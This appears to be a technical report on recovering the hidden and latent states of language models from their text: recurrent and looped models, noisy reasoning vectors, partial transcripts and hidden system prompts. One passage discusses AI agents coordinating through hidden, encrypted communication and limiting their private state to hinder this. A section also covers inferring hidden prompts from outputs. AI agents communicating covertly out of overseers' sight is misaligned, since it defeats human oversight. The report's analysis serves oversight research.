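Ravfogel and colleagues use such noise to study what an altered model would have written with the same random draws. They edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome. They then used the edited model, with noise inferred from the text, to regenerate 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The new versions named Rome in 54.6% of cases and Paris in the rest. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely generated student writing follows a reference text.

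The answer to such a question depends on how the program samples. The program could instead draw one number between 0 and 1 and write A if the number is below 0.73. The token probabilities would be the same, but the altered model might write something different.

### A random start for every token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a language model in which random numbers do enter the internal computation. The model, Huginn-0125, has 3.5 billion weights and processes each token as follows:

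1. Two layers turn the text into vectors, $e$.
2. The program fills a latent state, 5,280 numbers for each token, with random values.
3. Four layers compute a new latent state from the old one and $e$. The model repeats this step, typically 32 times.
4. Two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, the random start and the repeated step are

$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

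The model applies this recurrence repeatedly to the same token, so the latent state is not a hidden state in the sense of this report. However, the four repeated layers compute keys and values from the latent state and store them in the cache, which the model reads when it processes later tokens. The random numbers can therefore affect what the model carries forward without appearing in the text. The program draws about 53 million random numbers over 10,000 tokens.

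The design feeds $e$ in again at every pass, which is meant to make the effect of the random starting state fade. In the invented model, this effect does fade when the input is always 1. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Starting from 4, it goes to 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Both sequences approach 2, and the gap between them halves at each pass.

Geiping and colleagues report similar behavior in Huginn, where the latent state for a given token followed similar paths from different random starts. Their evidence is plots of selected examples. They also found that the states for some tokens never settle, and instead circle in an orbit or drift in one direction. Two runs could follow the same orbit and still be at different points on it when the program stops.

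Li, Lu and Ni (2026), in *FlyingStart*, measured how fast the effect of the start fades. On average, a random start was 1.17 times as far from the final state as that state is from zero, and each pass multiplied the distance by about 0.745. After $k$ passes, the remaining distance is therefore about $1.17 \times 0.745^k$:

| Passes | Distance left, relative to the size of the final state |
|---|---|
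| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 0.01% |

After 20 passes, the random start typically affects the final latent state no more than rounding to bf16, which can change a single number by up to 0.4%. A replay with different random numbers would therefore recover that state very closely, but not exactly.

The match is worse when a server saves time by stopping once the latent state changes little from one pass to the next. In tests by Li and colleagues, the setting that needed the fewest passes to keep the full accuracy of 32 passes used about 11 per token. That would leave a distance of about 5%, so the replayed state would be noticeably different.

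Parts of the cache also depend more strongly on the random starting state. By default, Huginn stores separate keys and values for every pass. During the first pass, the latent state is still mostly noise, so a replay with different random numbers would produce quite different entries for that pass. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the entries from the last pass.

Estimates differ on how quickly disturbances fade in Huginn. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that each pass multiplied small disturbances by 0.892. At that rate, 2.6% of a disturbance would remain after 32 passes, compared with less than 0.01% at a rate of 0.745. The two papers measured different things, so both figures may be correct, but the slower rate would make the replay much less exact. For another recurrent model, Sona, the factor was 1.069. A disturbance would then grow by about 70% over the model's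 eight passes, and a replay from a different random start might never come close to the original.

Two other papers looked at whether the latent state settles at all:

- *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) ran Huginn and four models from another family, Parcae, on 1,000 texts and found that the states changed less and less as the passes went on. This supports the claim that they settle, but it doesn't show that different starts lead to the same place.
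- *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that Huginn's tokens settle after different numbers of passes, so a fixed number can leave some of them unfinished.

A model of this kind can also work without a random start. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) describes the Ouro design, which starts from the token's own embedding. Li and colleagues propose FlyingStart, which computes the starting point by multiplying the previous token's final latent state and the current input by a fixed matrix. On 5,078 mathematics problems, under the same stopping rule, Huginn solved 60.5% with FlyingStart and 60.4% with a random start, and it used 15% fewer layers per token with FlyingStart. The method was meant to save computation, but it also removes the private randomness from these starting points, so a replay could recompute them.

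Geiping and colleagues also tried adding new noise after every pass, but found no benefit in preliminary experiments. This noise would make the hidden state harder to recover by replay, because noise added at the last pass would have no later passes in which to fade.

### Noise in continuous thoughts

Some language models reason in vectors instead of words. At each reasoning step, the model produces a vector that becomes its next input, and it writes ordinary tokens only when it reaches the answer. According to *LEPO* (2026), earlier methods of this kind always gave the same output for the same input. A replay could therefore recompute the vectors from the question. But the model couldn't try several lines of reasoning and learn from the best one, so researchers began to add noise.

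In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), each reasoning step takes an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, and adds random noise to it. *GTS* (2026) instead trains a separate component to choose a suitable distribution of noise for the context. *DLaR* (2026) describes a third approach, which adds Gumbel noise to the weights of the average:

$$z_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

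Here $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $z_i$ is that token's weight in the average. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. When $\tau$ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the token that Gumbel-max would choose.

At $\tau = 1$, the two draws that both gave A in the earlier table lead to different inputs. The first gives A a weight of 0.67 and the second 0.57. Starting from 0.5, the invented model moves to a state of 0.92 after the first draw and 0.82 after the second. With ordinary sampling it reached 1.25 both times, because choosing a token removed the difference between the draws.

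A list of the most probable tokens at each reasoning step wouldn't be enough to recover the state either. In one version of the method in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, the average is just a single token's embedding, but the program still adds noise to it. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) points out that an embedding with such noise will almost never equal a mixture of a few token embeddings. A replay that used only ordinary tokens would therefore give the model a different input.

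An operator can avoid the problem by saving the noise vectors as part of the full input record. Saving the random seed takes much less space and lets the replay generate the same noise. If the operator saves neither, a reader can at best work out how probable each state is.

### Recovering probabilities

Suppose a program tosses a fair coin before it starts writing and stores the result as a bit. If the bit is 1, each token is H with probability 0.9 and T with probability 0.1. If the bit is 0, the probabilities are reversed. The program never outputs the bit, and the text begins H, H, T.

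The probability of this text is

- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the bit is 1, and
- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if the bit is 0.

Both values of the bit were equally likely at the start, so the probability that it is 1 is now 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9. A reader who guesses 1 would be wrong one time in ten. The reader can also predict that the next token will be H with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

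More text would help in this case. Each H multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by nine, and each T divides them by nine. Once the text contains five more H's than T's, the odds are 59,049 to 1.

If the private state keeps changing at random, the uncertainty may never go away. Suppose the bit has a 10% chance of flipping between one token and the next. After H, H, T, the probability that it is now 1 is only 0.45. Even an endless run of H's would not raise that probability above 0.986, because the bit might have flipped just before the last token.

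The same calculation works for any private state with a finite number of values. Let $\pi_t(s)$ be the probability that the state is $s$, given the text up to token $t$. Let $P(x, s \mid s', x_{<t})$ be the probability that a program with private state $s'$ and earlier text $x_{<t}$ writes $x$ and moves to state $s$. Then

$$\pi_t(s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} P(x_t, s \mid s', x_{<t})\,\pi_{t-1}(s')}{\sum_{r}\sum_{s'} P(x_t, r \mid s', x_{<t})\,\pi_{t-1}(s')}$$

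The numerator sums the probabilities of all the ways to write the recorded token and end in state $s$. The denominator sums the numerator over all possible end states, so it is the token's probability given the earlier text. This procedure is called filtering.

A standard recurrent model is a special case in the formula. It starts in one known state, and each recorded token leads to exactly one new state, so all the probability stays on a single state. A model with noisy thought vectors has far too many possible states to list. A reader could approximate the distribution by replaying the text many times with new random numbers and giving more weight to the runs in which the recorded tokens were more likely, but this could take a very large number of runs.

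### Replacing private state with computation

In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) investigate what a program can do only with private state. They study programs that write one token at a time. At each step, the program can reread the whole text, draw new random numbers, and pass up to $k$ bits of private state to the next step. They call a program stateless if it passes on no private state. By this definition, an ordinary language model is stateless however large its cache is, since rerunning the model on the text can rebuild the cache.

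Their theorem is that a stateless program can approximate any program with $k$ bits of private state, but it may have to be roughly $2^k$ times as large. More precisely, suppose the original writes $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ entries, and each step is a circuit of at most $B$ logic gates. Up to a constant factor, each step of the stateless version then needs at most

$$\frac{n^3\, V\, 2^k}{\delta}\left(B + \log^3\frac{n V 2^k}{\delta}\right)$$

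gates. Here $\delta$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two programs' distributions over complete texts differ. With $\delta = 0.01$, the probability that a text has any given property differs by at most six percentage points between the two programs.

The stateless program estimates the private state by trial and error. With 1,000 trials per step, it would continue the text H, H, T roughly as follows:

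1. It runs the original program's first step 1,000 times. About 500 trials have a private bit of 1, and 450 of these write H. Of the 500 with a bit of 0, only 50 write H. It keeps the 500 trials that match the text.
2. It draws 1,000 bits at random from the trials it kept, which gives about 900 ones and 100 zeros, and runs the second step with them. About 810 of the ones and 10 of the zeros write H.
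3. It draws 1,000 bits from those, which gives about 988 ones and 12 zeros, and runs the third step. About 99 of the ones and 11 of the zeros write T.
4. It draws one bit from these 110 trials and uses it to write the fourth token.

The last bit is 1 with probability 0.9, as in the exact calculation. The program repeats the procedure before each new token. Arnon and colleagues also give every possible state a little extra weight, so that none disappears by chance.

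The construction uses trials because the theorem does not assume that anyone can calculate the probabilities in the filtering formula. This makes the theorem more general, but the construction needs a very large number of trials. To guarantee $\delta = 0.01$, it needs 25,600 trials per step for a text of four H's and T's, and about $2 \times 10^{16}$ for 10,000 tokens from the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-9B, even if there is only one private bit. Someone who could calculate the probabilities would only have to keep track of that bit's two possible values.

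### Why the cost doubles with each bit

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can tell apart from random symbols. A program with $k$ bits of private state can store a $k$-bit seed and write the string one piece at a time. A stateless program has to work out how the string continues from its beginning alone. Arnon and colleagues suggest that the stateless program would in effect have to try every seed. A 20-bit seed has about a million possible values, and a 128-bit seed has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

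(A server that computes its sampling noise from a 64-bit seed is in a similar position. Usually only one seed will fit a long transcript, but with a good generator, finding it could mean trying up to 18 quintillion. Replay of the model's state doesn't require it, since the tokens are enough.)

Another example in the paper is a program that writes a large number followed by its prime factors. A program with private state can do this easily by picking the primes, remembering them and writing their product first. A stateless program would have to factor the number it had just written, which is believed to be infeasible for large numbers. In this case the text does determine the private state, so the state is hidden only by the difficulty of computing it.

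These examples make the factor of $2^k$ plausible, but they don't prove that every method needs it. Arnon and colleagues prove the narrower result that a method needs at least $\tfrac{3}{8} \cdot 2^k$ samples to reach moderate accuracy in the worst case if random samples are its only source of information about the distribution of private states. A method that can inspect the program might do better.

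They also see a use for the theorem in AI safety. Secret communication between AI agents might depend on encryption, which needs pseudorandom strings. An agent with very little private state can't reliably produce such strings by itself, so limiting the state could make some kinds of hidden coordination harder. For texts of 10,000 tokens, "very little" means on the order of 13 bits, since the theorem gives a practical kind of bound only when $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

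### Matching the text without recovering the state

A stateless program of this kind reproduces the original's next-token probabilities but not its private state. Suppose the hidden bit in the H, H, T example is 0. The original program then writes H next with probability 0.1, while the stateless program writes it with probability 0.82. The second figure is far off for this run, but it is correct as an average over all runs that begin H, H, T, because the bit is 1 in nine out of ten of them.

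The stateless program doesn't keep the bit it draws. If it writes H as the fourth token, it estimates the bit again from H, H, T, H and gets a probability of 0.988 that it is 1. The text it has already written keeps its later choices consistent, so over many runs it produces the same patterns as a program that has a fixed bit.

In an extreme case, a program might store a random bit that never affects any token. No reader could then do better than guess the bit, and a stateless program could match the first program's output perfectly without estimating anything.

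The bound is too weak to be useful for large states. If the roughly 400 million bits in the recurrent state matrices of Qwen3.5-9B were all private, the factor $2^k$ would have about 120 million digits. But the text determines those bits, so none of them count as private, and the bound doesn't make the state any harder to replay.

Huginn's 5,280 random numbers per token would also make the bound astronomically large if they all counted as private state. But if its latent state contracts as Li and colleagues measured, a replay with different random numbers would reach nearly the same final latent state. The theorem's bound depends only on how many values the private state could have, so it stays large even when the noise barely affects the final state. To find out how well a replay would work for a model with noisy latent states, researchers would have to measure whether its later steps shrink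 or amplify the noise.

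## When the reader has only part of the text

Someone who has only the last 2,000 tokens of the wiped model's text can start from a zero state at token 8,001 and process the text from there. The result will be close to the lost state in layers that forget quickly, but not in layers that retain old information.

An operator can also deliberately withhold text, such as a system prompt, and the reader may not know that anything is missing.

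### How many recent tokens are enough

As shown earlier, a reader of the invented model who lacks the first of the inputs 1, 0, 1 computes a state of 1 instead of 1.25. The gap was 1 when the reader started, and it halved with each of the two shared inputs, to 0.25.

More generally, let $D$ be the initial gap and $\rho$ the contraction factor. After $k$ shared tokens, the gap is at most $\rho^k D$. A reader who can tolerate a gap of $\delta$ therefore needs $\rho^k D \le \delta$, and taking logarithms gives

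$$k \ge \frac{\ln(D/\delta)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

To make the gap a thousand times smaller, the reader needs roughly this many tokens:

| Contraction factor | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.96 | 170 |
| 0.99 | 690 |
| 0.998 | 3,450 |
| 0.9999 | 69,000 |

Loo and colleagues measured a median decay factor of 0.96 in a typical layer and 0.998 in the layer with the slowest decay. After 2,000 tokens, almost nothing of the initial gap would remain at 0.96, about 2% at 0.998 and 82% at 0.9999. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, the gap may never shrink.

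### A bound that doesn't require the missing state

A reader who starts from zero has an initial gap equal to the size of the missing state, which they don't know. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, solve this by calculating how large the state could possibly be. They call a recurrent model stable if there is a number $\lambda$ below 1 such that

$$\|F(h, x) - F(h', x)\| \le \lambda\,\|h - h'\|$$

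for all states $h$ and $h'$ and every input $x$. This $\lambda$ is a contraction factor that holds for any text.

Suppose that no input is larger than $B$, that changing the input changes the new state by at most $L$ times as much, and that a zero state with a zero input stays at zero. At each step, the size of the state is then at most $\lambda$ times its old size plus $LB$. If it starts from zero, it can never exceed $LB/(1-\lambda)$. Using this as the initial gap, with a tolerated gap of $\varepsilon$, gives Miller and Hardt's result:

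$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\frac{LB}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}$$

If the invented model receives only zeros and ones, then $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $L = B = 1$, so its state never exceeds 2. The last 11 tokens determine the state to within 0.001, no matter how many tokens came before them.

The same result means the model has little memory of older text. If the last 11 tokens fix the state to within 0.001, everything earlier can change it by no more than about that amount. Miller and Hardt conclude that stable models have no long-term memory. If a designer makes the state depend strongly on older text, a reader can't rebuild it from recent text alone.

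Miller and Hardt tested how stability affects performance by training simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on four tasks, then retraining them with the weights adjusted after every step to keep the models stable. The simple networks did about as well as before. The LSTMs did about as well on music and travel queries but worse at modelling language, with their word-level perplexity rising from 95.7 to 113.2 (lower is better).

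Miller and Hardt found that the unconstrained models behaved stably on the data they processed, though other inputs could have made them unstable. This weakens the case that language needs a longer memory than a stable model has. Their networks were small and had one recurrent layer, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a modern model.

### When the following text decides

A single contraction factor has to cover the worst possible text. Mamba-2 computes its decay factor $\alpha_t$ anew at each token, so the actual gap may shrink much faster. In the first layer, what remains of the missing state after $k$ tokens is

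$$\alpha_k \cdots \alpha_2\,\alpha_1\,S_{\text{missing}}$$

A reader with the weights can calculate this product from the tokens they have, though the first few add a small error because the convolution lacks its earlier inputs. A single token with $\alpha = 0.001$ removes as much of the old state as 690 tokens with $\alpha = 0.99$.

In a nonlinear network, whether the gap closes at all can depend on the text that follows. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, said that a network has echo states if its current state depends only on its input history, whatever state it was in long ago. In one example, he started a 100-unit network from zero, ran it for 300 steps and discarded the first 100 steps, by which time the effect of the starting state had died out.

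Jaeger also describes a network with a single unit that follows the rule

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

If every input is 0, any positive starting state moves towards 0.96 and any negative one towards −0.96. A reader who missed the beginning can't work out the state's sign, however many zeros follow. If every input is instead between 3 and 4, the network has echo states. Starting from 0.96 and −0.96, two inputs of 3 reduce the gap from 1.92 to about 0.0001.

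Checking whether a network has echo states is hard in general. Jaeger proved that it does if its recurrent weight matrix shortens every nonzero vector, meaning its largest singular value is below 1. He considered this condition too strict, and in his experience it was enough for the matrix's spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) to be below 1. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* gives counterexamples to this popular rule. A matrix with small eigenvalues can still widen the gap between two hidden states for several steps, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a reader who starts partway through the text will recover the hidden state.

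Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, distinguish several meanings of "forgetting" that researchers had often treated as the same:

- A network is input forgetting if two different histories lead to nearly the same state once they have shared enough recent inputs.
- It is state forgetting if this is true of any two starting states, including states that no history could have produced.

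A reader who starts from a zero state relies on state forgetting, because the original model might never be in that state after real text. Ortega and Rossmannek also distinguish between processing new text after the gap and trying to recover the state at a fixed point by obtaining more of the text before it. Convergence in one case doesn't imply convergence in the other, but a fixed contraction factor below 1 is enough for both.

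### Errors in higher layers

The bound above assumes that the reader has the correct inputs to the layer. A reader with only the end of a text has the correct inputs to the first layer but not to the layers above it, because the first layer's errors carry into their inputs.

Suppose a second layer takes the invented model's state as its input and follows the same rule, $g_t = \tfrac{1}{2}g_{t-1} + h_t$. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, its states are 1, 1 and 1.75. A reader who starts at the second input gets 0 and then 1. The reader's final value is off by 0.75 in the second layer, compared with 0.25 in the first.

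If both layers have the contraction factor $\rho$ and an initial gap of 1, the gap in the second layer after $k$ tokens is

$$(1 + k)\,\rho^k$$

The factor $\rho^k$ eventually shrinks the gap toward zero, but this takes longer. With $\rho = 0.99$, reducing the gap to a thousandth takes about 1,400 tokens instead of 690. Each further layer of this kind increases the number of tokens needed.

Attention layers cause a more serious problem because they don't have to forget anything. In Qwen3.5-9B, this can affect every recurrent layer except the first three, which come before the first attention layer. If the original text defined a variable at token 50 and used it at token 9,900, the attention layer could look up the definition. A replay of only the last 2,000 tokens lacks the definition, so the attention layer may send a different vector to the layers above. If these differences change a recurrent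 state by up to $c$ at each token, the replayed state can stay up to $c/(1-\rho)$ away from the original, however many recent tokens the reader has.

The reader can therefore expect to recover parts of the first three recurrent layers quite well, but can't count on this for the other 21.

### SuffixReplay

SuffixReplay, the approximate method for servers mentioned earlier, avoids the attention problem by saving more than text. When the server first processes a prompt, it keeps two things:

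- the complete key-value cache of the attention layers, and
- the vectors that enter each group of consecutive recurrent layers, at the last 4 of every 64 positions.

The server rebuilds a state by starting each group from zero and running it over the most recent saved vectors. The number of vectors is 5% of the text's length in tokens, up to a limit such as 512. Each group has its own saved inputs, so an error in one group doesn't reach the next.

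SuffixReplay's tests use saved vectors from a run over the full text. These vectors and the cache already reflect the beginning of the text, so someone with only the last 2,000 tokens couldn't run the replay this way. The test results therefore don't show how well a replay from recent text alone would work.

SuffixReplay also skips 60 of every 64 tokens, so the contraction bound doesn't apply to it. For example, a model with the rule $h_t = 0.99h_{t-1} + x_t$ that has received a long series of ones has a state close to 100. Processing just the last 2,048 tokens from zero would give almost the same number. But SuffixReplay would have saved vectors at only 128 of those positions, and running the rule over 128 ones from zero gives about 72.

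*Tail-Replay* (2026), an earlier method from the same group, replays an unbroken stretch at the end of the text, such as the last 5% or 10%. That would be 500 or 1,000 of the wiped model's 10,000 tokens. In a head with a decay factor of 0.998, the state missing at the start of the replay would still have 37% of its original weight after 500 tokens and 14% after 1,000.

Liu and colleagues tested SuffixReplay on questions about long documents (the LongBench benchmark) and on artificial tasks that involve finding or following information in a long text (RULER). They processed a document, rebuilt the recurrent states at its end and then gave the model the question. The following scores are relative to those of the same model with exact states:

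| Model | Saved vectors replayed | LongBench questions | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 128 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 512 | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | 99.1% | 100% |

With each model's recommended limit, the averages range from 91.4 to 100%. (The paper's conclusion claims at least 94%, which doesn't fit its own RULER result for OLMo.)

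Even with 16 vectors, Qwen3.5-4B kept about 95% of its full score. A state built from 16 positions is unlikely to be close to the original, so most of the information the model used probably came from the intact attention cache. OLMo was more sensitive to the number of vectors. On a task that requires following variables through 16,000 tokens, its relative score was 38.5% with 16 vectors and 91.8% with 512.

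### Why two tests of SuffixReplay disagree

Wang and Wang got worse results with Qwen3.5-9B than Liu and colleagues did in their test of Qwen3.5-4B, which kept 98.7% of its score at 32,000 tokens with 128 vectors. On variable tracking at 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B lost 15 to 18% of its score when SuffixReplay used 128 vectors and 13 to 17% when it used up to 512.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Wang and Wang found a low rate of identical answers, but those answers could still score well, because an answer can change its wording and still be correct. This can't explain the loss on variable tracking, which both teams scored for correctness.

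The teams also used different models, and OLMo's results show that this can matter a great deal. But Liu and colleagues found hardly any loss in two Qwen models, one smaller than the 9B model and one larger, so it would be surprising if the 9B model were much more sensitive than both.

A difference in the software or the test questions seems more likely. Wang and Wang ran their own version inside a serving program, while Liu and colleagues measured quality with a separate reference implementation. Running both versions on the same model and questions would settle the matter.

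Until then, a high average score is weak evidence that an approximate state is safe to use for a particular task. The losses in both papers were largest where a model had to keep track of something through a long text.

### Cached entries that outlast their tokens

Transformers have a similar problem when a program deletes part of the key-value cache. The remaining entries can still depend on tokens whose entries were deleted.

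A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, so the program can delete older cache entries. If the window covers two tokens and the layer outputs the sum of the inputs in the window, the inputs 1, 0, 1 give the outputs 1, 1, 1, which the next layer caches.

After the third token, both layers keep entries for tokens 2 and 3 only. A reader who has only those two tokens calculates 0 and 1 for the second layer's cache instead of 1 and 1, because the second layer's entry for token 2 still reflects token 1, whose own entry is gone.

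If every one of $L$ layers has a window of $w$ tokens, rebuilding all the remaining entries can take the last

$$L(w-1) + 1$$

tokens. In the example, this is three. With 30 layers and a window of 1,000, it is about 30,000. Beyond that point, older text has no effect at all, whereas in a recurrent layer it usually fades without disappearing completely. Most models with sliding windows also have some full-attention layers, however, and these can carry the effect of the first token forward indefinitely.

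Some programs save memory by evicting individual cache entries that seem unimportant. A reader who has the whole text can still get the wrong cache, because an ordinary replay lets later tokens attend to entries that the original run had already deleted. The reader also needs to know which entries the program evicted and when. If the program follows a fixed rule, the replay can apply the same rule, although a rounding difference could make the replay evict a different entry.

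Transformer-XL, an older transformer design, processes text in segments and lets each layer attend to vectors saved from the previous segment. It computed those vectors partly from the segment before that. The saved output of the third layer can therefore depend on text from three segments earlier, even if the program no longer has that text.

### What a user can reconstruct from the output

A user may see everything a model writes without knowing what text it started from. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, investigate how much the output then reveals. (They are a different team from SuffixReplay's.)

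They describe a language model as a window of $C$ tokens. At each step, the program drops the oldest token and adds a new one, $u$, at the end:

$$(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_C) \;\rightarrow\; (x_2, \dots, x_C, u), \qquad u = \pi(\phi(x_1, \dots, x_C))$$

Here $\phi$ is the model, which turns the window into a vector of scores, and $\pi$ is the rule that chooses a token from those scores. According to the theorem, if both are deterministic, then after $t$ steps an observer can reconstruct the last $t$ tokens in the window, and after $C$ steps the whole window.

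The proof only has to follow the tokens through the window. The newest position holds the token the model has just produced, the position before it holds the previous token, and so on. If the window has four positions and the model has written "the cat", the window contains two tokens the user doesn't know, followed by "the cat". After the model writes two more tokens, the unknown ones have left the window and the user knows all of it. A user who also knows the initial text knows the whole window from the start.

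Anyone with the weights can then compute the model's internal activations from the window, because $\phi$ is deterministic. This works even if the model samples tokens randomly, as long as the user sees the tokens.

The theorem has limited use in practice. A model with a window of 100,000 tokens would have to write 100,000 tokens before all of the unknown text left the window. The theorem also assumes that the model computes each step from the current window alone, so it doesn't cover cached entries that remain after their tokens leave the window, or a recurrent hidden state, which can reflect text from before the last $C$ tokens.

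### Hidden prompts

A system prompt prevents this reconstruction because the server keeps it at the front of the window however much the model writes. Liu and colleagues represented it with an extra position the user can't see and tested whether the user could work out its contents from the output.

They used two open models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, and always chose the most probable next token. For each visible prompt, they tried many possible contents of the hidden position and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The table gives the largest share of possibilities that produced identical text:

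| Hidden content | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| One fixed vector, the average of ten random token embeddings | 70% | 15% |
| A weighted mix of the top $m$ candidates from the previous step, with $m$ unknown | 80% | 30% |

In the GPT-2 test with fixed tokens, there were 100 possibilities, and 35 of them led to the same text. A user who saw that text could rule out 65 but could not tell the remaining 35 apart. If all the tokens were equally likely at first, the user's uncertainty would fall from 6.6 bits to 5.1.

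Liu and colleagues also tried a running average of the mixes from all previous steps, in which the weight of older content halves at each step. The user couldn't always identify the setting in this case either.

A user can do better with a well-chosen question. Liu and colleagues optimized a prompt to make GPT-2 respond differently to different hidden tokens. In a test with 1,000 possible tokens, the largest group of tokens that produced identical text shrank to about 1%. But the optimized prompt consisted of vectors, so a user couldn't type it into a chat window.

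These 2024 results are for models that were already fairly old, with a hidden prompt of only one token. A single extra token may have little effect on the most probable continuation. A real system prompt is usually much longer, so it can affect the output more, but there are also vastly more possible prompts.

Random sampling can help a reader who has a list of candidate prompts. If the program always takes the most probable token, the reader cannot distinguish between two prompts that produce the same text. With sampling, the reader can compare how probable the recorded text is under each prompt. If each token is on average 1% more probable under the true prompt than under a rival, 1,000 tokens multiply the odds in favour of the true prompt by about 21,000.

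If the missing text is a system prompt at the start of the conversation, the reader may not need to identify it to recover a purely recurrent state. If the model contracts quickly enough, any prompt leads to nearly the same state after a long visible conversation. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, the attention layers have access to the prompt at every later token, so its influence can last throughout the conversation.

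### Vectors fed back instead of tokens

Liu and colleagues prove that reconstruction can also fail without a system prompt if the model feeds vectors back to itself. In their second theorem, multiplication by a matrix $K$ replaces the choice of a token, so the next input is $K\phi(x)$. For some deterministic models and some choices of $K$, an observer can then determine neither the initial state nor the current one.

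The idea is to find a model whose states stay within a region where the visible output is always the same. For instance, a model could store a number, feed it back unchanged at every step and display the nearest whole number. The user sees an endless series of zeros whether the number starts at 0.2 or 0.4.

The published proof doesn't clearly distinguish the visible output from the vector that the model feeds back. The distinction is essential because a user who saw every fed-back vector could track them through the window, just as in the first theorem.

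The theorem shows only that some models of this kind hide their states. If the stored number halved at each step, a user would see the same zeros but would know the number was approaching zero. The theorem also assumes that the user doesn't know the starting state, so it doesn't rule out recomputing noise-free thought vectors from the complete question.

### Hidden reasoning and summaries

An operator can also hide text in the middle of a conversation, such as a tool's output or the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Even a hidden token that adds nothing to the state can change it. The invented model halves its state each time it reads a token, so if it reads 1, 0, 1 and the reader doesn't know about the 0, the reader calculates $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + 1 = 1.5$ instead of 1.25.

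What the server does with old reasoning matters too. Suppose the invented model reads a question, 1, then writes a hidden reasoning token, 1, and a visible answer, 0. There are two possibilities for the next turn:

- If the server continues from the existing state, that state is 0.75.
- If the server removes the reasoning and processes the visible text again, the state is 0.5.

In the first case, the reader needs the reasoning as well as the visible text to recover the state. In the second, replaying the visible text gives the correct state, although the reasoning may have influenced which answer the model wrote. The reader can't tell from the transcript alone which case applies.

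Summaries create the opposite problem, where the user can have too much text. To save space, a server might replace the first 8,000 tokens of a conversation with a 500-token summary and process only the summary and the remaining text. If the user replays all the original messages, the resulting state reflects details the summary left out, and the user can't correct this without seeing the summary.

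Encrypting the summary or the reasoning doesn't change what the model computes. If the server gives the user an encrypted copy and decrypts it when the user sends it back, the operator can replay the conversation exactly. The user holds the same information but can't read it without the key.

Someone with the weights may be able to regenerate hidden reasoning, because the model produced it. If they know all the earlier input and the program always chose the most probable token, they can run the model again from the question. They can do the same with sampled text if they also have the random seed and settings. Rounding differences can still make the new run diverge from the original, as in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment. The visible answer provides a partial check, since regenerated reasoning that leads to a different answer is probably wrong.

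Without the seed, the reader can only generate plausible versions of the reasoning and give more weight to those that make the visible answer likely. The reader can't do even this for a hidden tool result, such as a private document or a stock price from a particular moment, unless the same data is available elsewhere.

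## State carried over from earlier sessions

The missing text can also be an entire earlier conversation. If the wiped model had started this week's 10,000-token session with a hidden state left over from last week, a complete transcript of the session would not be enough to rebuild the lost state.

### What the initial state adds

In the invented model, $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t$, the inputs 1, 0, 1 take the state from 0 to 1.25. If the model starts from $h_0 = 2$ instead, the same inputs produce the states 2, 1 and 1.5. The final state is 0.25 higher because the initial 2 has been halved three times.

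The unrolled Mamba-2 update shown earlier splits in the same way, and so does any other linear recurrence. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write the update as $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$. Unrolling it gives

$$h_t = \underbrace{A_t \cdots A_1\, h_0}_{\text{inherited}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{t} A_t \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j x_j}_{\text{from the current text}}$$

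A replay from zero computes only the second term.

The part of the hidden state inherited from earlier sessions usually fades as the text gets longer. In Gated DeltaNet, new text can also erase an inherited value almost immediately by writing under the same key.

In a model with several layers, the contributions of the inherited state and the current text are harder to separate, because an inherited state in one layer changes what the current text contributes in the layers above. A reader therefore needs $h_0$ before replaying the session, and can't start from a zero state and add the inherited part afterwards.

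### Chains of saved sessions

The simplest way to get a nonzero initial state is to save the state at the end of one conversation and load it at the start of the next. If $s_n$ is the state after session $n$ and $X_n$ is the full input record of that session, then

$$s_n = G(s_{n-1}, X_n), \qquad s_0 = 0$$

The update from one session to the next has the same form as the token-by-token update, so the same induction applies. The state after session $n$ depends on sessions 1 through $n$, so recomputing it requires all of their records in order.

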